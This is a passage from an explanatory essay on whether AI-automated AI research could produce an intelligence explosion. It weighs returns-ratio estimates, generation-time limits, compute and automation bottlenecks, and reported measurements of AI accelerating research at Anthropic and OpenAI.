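Researchers usually estimate the returns ratio by comparing two past growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, giving most weight to the computing needed to run a model. On this measure, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives a ratio of 1.07.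 Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to produce the next doubling.

Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
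| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they are consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down. The central estimates alone imply very different timelines. If β is 0.5, the chess ratio of 0.83 gives an r of about 0.92, and the language-model ratio of 1.89 gives about 1.45. A thousandfold gain would then take almost 14 years on the chess estimate and about three on the language-model estimate.

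Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified.

The least certain input is the growth rate of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a ratio of 1. But it also lists published estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples, those figures give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1. AI companies hold most of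 the data that would narrow this range. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to obtain. It also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of the arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The returns ratio applies when AI does all the research. People still do part of it, so a gain in AI capability has a weaker effect on research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, a one-point rise on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, about 60 per cent of what is needed, though they think the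 effect has been growing.

### Each trip round the loop takes time

In the growth equation, any gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether unlimited growth is possible even in theory.

If the generation time never changes, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains. For example, when r is 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the same rule with a fixed generation time produces growth that is much faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. Capability could become infinite by a given date only if the generation time shrank towards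 zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before then.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes half a year:

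2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the researchers would be infinitely fast. Ord uses the example to isolate the effect of each generation taking less time than the last, and he notes that real chips have needed more and more labour and money to keep improving.

Suppose a generation must take at least three months, which Chan and colleagues say is about how long a large training run can take today. After four years the AI researchers would be 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed would then grow 16-fold every year. They would reach a thousandfold gain after five and a quarter years, compared with just under four in Solomonoff's version. If the minimum were one year, that gain would take 11 years. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but only a long minimum makes the interval much longer.

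Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time between generations of AI. A system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but without a better model those gains would soon run out. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines would take decades. In the explosion Ord describes, AI at first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work and generations become shorter, the growth rate itself rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Finally, AI levels off as it approaches some limit.

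It would be hard to tell from the data which phase AI was in. Ord points out that the monthly growth rate of capability can keep rising forever without capability ever becoming infinite. Yet many readers of the economic models would conclude that it was heading for infinity if it grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. A short interval doesn't require an explosion either. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

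Ord also warns that A measures only efficiency in the standard model. The model therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each AI researcher no more able than before. He regards this as a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. But he notes that unlimited computing power might not help with tasks whose answers nobody can score, so efficiency could rise greatly while AI remained below human level at those tasks.

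### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will spread by how many people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a new system could make later research 10 per cent more productive, half of this benefit reaches the next system, and the same advance makes further progress 4 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 10 / 4, or 1.25. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

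More money or more researchers speed up progress in this model but do not change R. The length of the cycle limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.25 and each cycle takes half a year, the effect of a small improvement takes at least about 19 months to double, however much the developer spends.

Burtsev simulated the path from AGI to ASI on a scale where present AI is at 0 and the limit of the current research approach is at 1. He placed AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. He assumed that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and that progress would become harder as AI neared the limit. In the simulation, half of the potential benefit is realized at first and nearly all of it later. He set the delay at half a year and varied only the parameter a.

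| Feedback (a) | Years until AGI | Years until ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 years |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 years |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 years |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 months |

Burtsev says that he chose the values of *a* and the rate at which research gets harder to show different kinds of behaviour, and that no direct measurements establish either one, so these intervals are not forecasts. They depend just as much on where the thresholds are placed. Without feedback, AI reaches a level x on his scale after 24 × x / (1 − x) years. If ASI were at 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would arrive after 56 years and the interval would shrink from 72 years to 32, with no change in how research works.

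The simulation is more useful for understanding timing. Strong feedback brings AGI forward by about 20 years but ASI by about 91, because its effects accumulate. So a forecaster who is only slightly wrong about when human-level AI will arrive could be badly wrong about how long it will last. Feedback also shortens the interval between AGI and ASI without causing runaway growth. When a is 0.5, R never exceeds 1, yet the interval is 19 years shorter than without feedback. When a is 3, R has already fallen below 1 by the time AGI arrives, but research keeps the productivity it has gained, and the interval is 12 years instead of 72.

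Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would alone, because each one's advances help the others. In one of Burtsev's examples, three organisations that share results freely get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, despite putting in 20 per cent less effort than three secretive laboratories, which take 6.1 years. He chose those parameters for illustration too, but the mechanism is plausible, since AI researchers read one another's papers and change employers.

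### The objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from.

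Defenders of the explosion argument can accept all of this, because β already represents it. Other industries had both diminishing returns and slow-growing workforces. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They argue that once AI did all AI research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. Diminishing returns would then have to be much steeper to stop progress from accelerating.

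This reply shows that an explosion is possible, but Thorstad's complaint is that there is too little evidence for one, and he is still largely right. Some estimates of the returns ratio are above 1 and others are below. They also come from a period when people did the research, and they would have to hold over a range of efficiency that no one has explored.

A constant β may be too optimistic, because it assumes that ideas get harder to find at a steady rate but never run out. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, includes a ceiling on how efficient AI software can become, between 50 times and 100 million times its level at the start of 2025. If efficiency triples every year, AI would reach the low ceiling in the second half of 2028, leaving little room for an explosion in software alone. The high ceiling would leave room for almost 17 years of growth at that pace,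 or for a very large explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research requires testing ideas, and most tests use computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other development work. A million AIs doing research on the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

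A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that labour and experiments are equally important, so that doubling the researchers without adding experiments raises research effort by only 41 per cent. The exponent then becomes

r = 1 + λ/2 − β

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r falls from 1.1 to 0.8. A thousandfold gain then takes 21.5 years instead of about seven, and progress slows over time rather than accelerating.

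But better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a test that needs 1,000 chips today needs 500 next year, the same data centre can run twice as many, and r goes back to 1.1. Whether researchers can run more experiments in practice depends on how large each one has to be. If they can learn what works in the biggest models by testing small ones, efficiency gains let them run more tests. If every useful test has to be nearly as large as the latest frontier model, the gains are used up by making each test bigger, and the number of tests stays the same.

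In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies had combined researchers and computing power as the prices of each changed. Chan and colleagues conclude from the study that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, which is evidence against such a requirement, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing the results.

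### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model also treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do, so people have to do the rest however efficient AI becomes at its share.

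If people still do a fraction h of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise the output of research by a factor of at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−s))

Here s measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, with 0 meaning not at all. If s is 0 and people still do 10 per cent of the tasks, research can become at most ten times as productive, because all the researchers can concentrate on that tenth of the work. If s is 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the limit is about 370 times. Either way, acceleration eventually stops unless AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

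An explosion in this model therefore requires efficiency to rise fast enough to supply more AI researchers, and the human share of research to shrink fast enough to give them work. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the second, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. That is comfortably fast enough, with a returns ratio of 3.45. Efficiency is closer to the threshold, at 1.07. When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

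His confidence about automation depends on the assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. This is doubtful because AI's abilities are so uneven. Deciding which of two research directions to pursue might take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If AI remained unable to do a few short tasks like this for years, the share of the work done by humans would stop shrinking even as AI's time horizons kept growing.

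Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress to produce "growth spurts". Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches half the speed the hardware allows, it can become at most twice as fast. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply for a while, then slow down until people or a later AI system found a way to improve the other parts.

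They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI might become extremely good at making AI more efficient, a task with quick and clear measures of success, but improve much more slowly at the broader work that makes up most of the economy. AI research would then speed up dramatically while AI as a whole stayed short of superintelligence.

In reply to the general objection, Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and others that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks would resist or how much they would limit progress.

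### Waiting for the physical world

AI research happens mostly on computers, but DeepMind's standard for superintelligence covers virtually all cognitive tasks, including experimental science. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that intelligence helps a scientist choose which hypothesis to test but does not make the test faster.

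Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated an agent that tests one hypothesis after another and builds on those that succeed. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the most promising hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If that probability is i and a share p of all the hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

i + (1 − i) × p

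When one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with an i of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with an i of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. This ratio grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can't exceed nine, the ratio of the two values of i. In the simulations it reached 8.9.

Luuk then compared a digital field, where each test took one unit of time, with a physical field, where each took 100. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units to make every discovery in the physical field, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

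The result mostly follows from what Luuk put into the simulation. He made physical tests 100 times slower, and the best agent took about 95 times as long. The benefit of intelligence is capped because he defined intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed 1. A real superintelligence might run thousands of tests in parallel, design one experiment that settles many questions, or work out the answer from existing data. Luuk acknowledges that his model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results.

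The point still holds for work such as drug trials, which can go only as fast as the human body responds, but Luuk accepts that it applies much less to purely digital fields. The need for physical testing therefore gives little reason to expect the software loop to stall, but more reason to expect superintelligence to arrive unevenly. AI could be far ahead of human organisations in programming and mathematics for some years before it can outperform them in sciences that depend on slow experiments.

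## What is measured of AI doing AI research

The growth equation describes a company whose AI does all of its research. In real companies, people and AI still share the work, and some companies have begun to publish figures on AI's contribution. These figures measure four things: how much of the work AI does, how much faster people finish tasks with its help, how much faster the company's models improve, and how much each improvement adds to the research that produces the next. AI might do most of the work without speeding up progress much. It might also double the pace of progress once and never raise it again, which would roughly halve the interval without causing an explosion.

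### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose that a research project takes people ten weeks and that AI learns to do eight weeks' worth of it instantly. The other two weeks of work still take two weeks, so the project goes five times as fast, and no further improvement in AI's part of the work can make it go any faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people,

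speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is four times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 100 |

In this formula, p is a share of the time people would have needed. Companies often measure a share of output instead, and AI increases the amount of output. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Both figures would fit an engineer who still writes as much code as in 2024 and merges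 seven times that amount from Claude. Claude would then produce 87.5 per cent of the engineer's code without having taken over any of the old work.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that people provide only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate work like their own, the true share is lower. Even if the 26 per cent is accurate and Claude does that work instantly, the research as a whole would be at most 1.4 times as fast.

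The rise between the two published figures is more striking than the level. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two figures similarly reaches 100 per cent in November 2027. But extending the line assumes that the last parts of the work are no harder to automate than the parts Claude took over this summer.

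OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

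OpenAI is using more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite its statement in July that the share of research computing it uses to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is evidence that OpenAI finds the work valuable, but it measures what goes into the research rather than what comes out. In the anonymous newsletter *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement on 17 November. Even if the newsletter is right, the rating is OpenAI's judgement of what the model can do and does not measure how much faster the company's research is going.

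### Faster tasks

Most estimates of the time AI saves come from asking the people who use it.

| Who answered | Model or date | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers in a METR survey | About March 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic researchers | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff | Best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |

In the survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked three differently worded questions about how much more value people produced because they had AI tools. It also asked what they spent on the tools and how much money they would accept to give them up, which is harder to exaggerate than a guess about productivity. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. It is double what Anthropic's staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian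 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR gives the Slack polls very little weight because staff answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for having too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

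A controlled experiment would give better evidence than the surveys. METR ran one in 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Repeating it has become difficult because developers now choose which tasks to submit partly by whether they could bear to do them without AI (METR 2026). If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will understate the gain, whereas the surveys probably overstate it. The true gain in early 2026 is therefore likely to be somewhere between none and fourfold, which is too wide a range to support many conclusions.

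### Research that other researchers would accept

Saving time is worth little if the results are wrong or unimportant. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a piece of code run faster. The same models have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. One would expect AI to do best at optimisation, because a program can score every attempt.

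Research also takes judgement about what to try next. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with the ones Claude would have made. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for models from 2025. This suggests that AI's research judgement is improving, though choosing the next step in a project is a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

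Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a budget, six days, and unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because nobody had published the answers, the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote two papers, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

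Two papers are a very small sample, the original researchers may have favoured their own approach, and both companies have since released stronger models. Yet unlike the other measures, this test shows whether specialists would accept the resulting papers. AI did all of the engineering on these projects but produced no paper that specialists would accept. If experienced researchers have to supply what was missing, their time will limit how fast a company can go, however little the engineering costs.

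### How fast Anthropic's models improve

The pace at which a company's models improve reflects all of this, because wasted code and rejected ideas don't raise it. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor of more than two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

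METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a much fuller measurement. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power, staff and algorithmic efficiency. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

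Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. The estimates depend heavily on which models one includes.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
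| METR, adding models from other laboratories | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, thus did not report a sustained doubling. METR's figure is higher because three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October continue the steeper trend. As thezvi points out, one could still argue from the released models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The last two rows of the table come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

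The figure is lower when other laboratories are included, which suggests that some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Todd had raised this possibility about an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because the company had previously lagged on Epoch's index. He also suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which would only bring gains forward, and the company could not keep repeating them. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it measured.

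Progress can also speed up because people discover a better method. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered a great deal in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

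That is more than the 1.4 that would have resulted if Claude had instantly done the 26 per cent of research it led in August. If both figures are roughly right, much of the gain must come from Claude helping people with the other 74 per cent. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

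METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The tests consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani note in their news report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been greater than the old scores indicate, which would make the recent rate look faster than it was. These doubts are serious for anyone studying the interval between today's AI and superintelligence, because superintelligence also requires skill at tasks without clear answers.

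Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR takes no payment for its assessments but depends on the companies for access. It still reached its own conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

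### Whether each gain feeds the next

A doubled pace is a large change, but Good's loop requires the pace to keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues separate two conditions that people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost. Progress is self-sustaining when AI alone can accelerate it, without more researchers or computing power.

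AI might take over every research job and still make slower and slower progress, as happens when r is below 1. Progress could also accelerate while AI only assists people, if each new model made them productive enough. Because companies also keep hiring and buying chips, progress can accelerate for a time even if people still do some of the research and AI's contribution is too small to sustain the acceleration.

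Cunningham and colleagues calculated the threshold of 15 per cent per index point from past growth rates. On their figures, efficiency and research effort have grown equally fast, so the next tripling of efficiency requires another tripling of effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index. To sustain progress without outside help, a seven-point gain therefore has to triple research effort, which means raising it by a little over 15 per cent per point, compounded.

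Their estimate of the actual effect, 9 per cent per point, comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about what 9 per cent per point compounds to over 16 points. At that rate, seven more points would raise research effort by about 85 per cent, less than the 200 per cent that the loop needs.

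However, averaging over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The Slack polls would support this view if they were reliable. A doubling of productivity from one model to the next would exceed the threshold if the newer model were less than about five points ahead.

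There is also good reason to think 9 per cent is too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, while research uses a great deal of computing power as well. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point. The loop would then have to be five times as strong to sustain itself. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the loop would have to be about ten times as strong.

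Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), calculating that the feedback loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger before it can cause an explosion. METR's later findings do not contradict this. If AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, and that gain is spread over the same 16 points, each point has again added about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because METR measured the pace of progress rather than research effort, but it shows how a company's progress can speed up this much while its feedback loop remains weak.

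The calculation also treats an improvement in algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to the same increase in training compute, which may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms help only when a company also trains larger models. AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would then run out of useful improvements, however many ideas they had.

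Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, read the record very differently, putting more weight on the direction of change. AI led 1 per cent of Anthropic's research in March and 26 per cent in August, and OpenAI's systems now routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but once systems reach expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

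The speed-up formula gives them some support. The greatest possible speed-up rises from 1.4 to 2 times when AI's share of the work goes from 26 to 50 per cent, and from 10 to 100 times when it goes from 90 to 99 per cent. AI should therefore have little effect on progress while people still do most of the work, even if an explosion is coming, so a weak loop in 2026 is poor evidence that the loop will be weak in 2028. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues measured a period when people had not yet handed over the parts of research that would matter most.

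But Chan and colleagues' argument requires AI to take over those last parts too, and the evidence for that is thin. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote failed even though the engineering was fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues add that many people have noticed gains soon diminish when AI works on an algorithm by itself. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. However, METR is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

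Better data could narrow the disagreement quickly. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research budgets divide between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of the speed of its progress. A figure for the overall speed-up, even one larger than METR's, would not settle the main question unless Anthropic also disclosed how much each new model had added to its research productivity.

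## Whether a finished system stays at its level

AI research changes what the next model can do, but a finished model can change too. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and a stored copy of them stays the same indefinitely. But people use the weights only through a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory. Changes to the harness, the amount of computing spent on each question or the number of copies running can make the same weights more capable in practice. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, changes the weights themselves.

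### Putting a size on gains after training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed the techniques of the time and expressed their benefits in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a calculator raises a model's score on a test. If a model without one would need five times as much training compute to reach the same score, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

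| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent harness that assigns sub-tasks to copies of the model | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
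| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a gain of 5 equals about eight months of progress and a gain of 20 about 16 months. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so many more people could afford to improve a model than to build one.

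But these gains apply to particular tests. InstructGPT's huge gain was in following instructions, and the same fine-tuning brought no improvement on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. Developers also now include several of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and instruction-following, in ordinary training before release, so a model released in 2026 probably has less room for this kind of improvement than one released in 2020.

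### One model with two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published both of the model's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

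*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

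The two headline scores come from different rows of the results table. At the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at high. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result without the adapter. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

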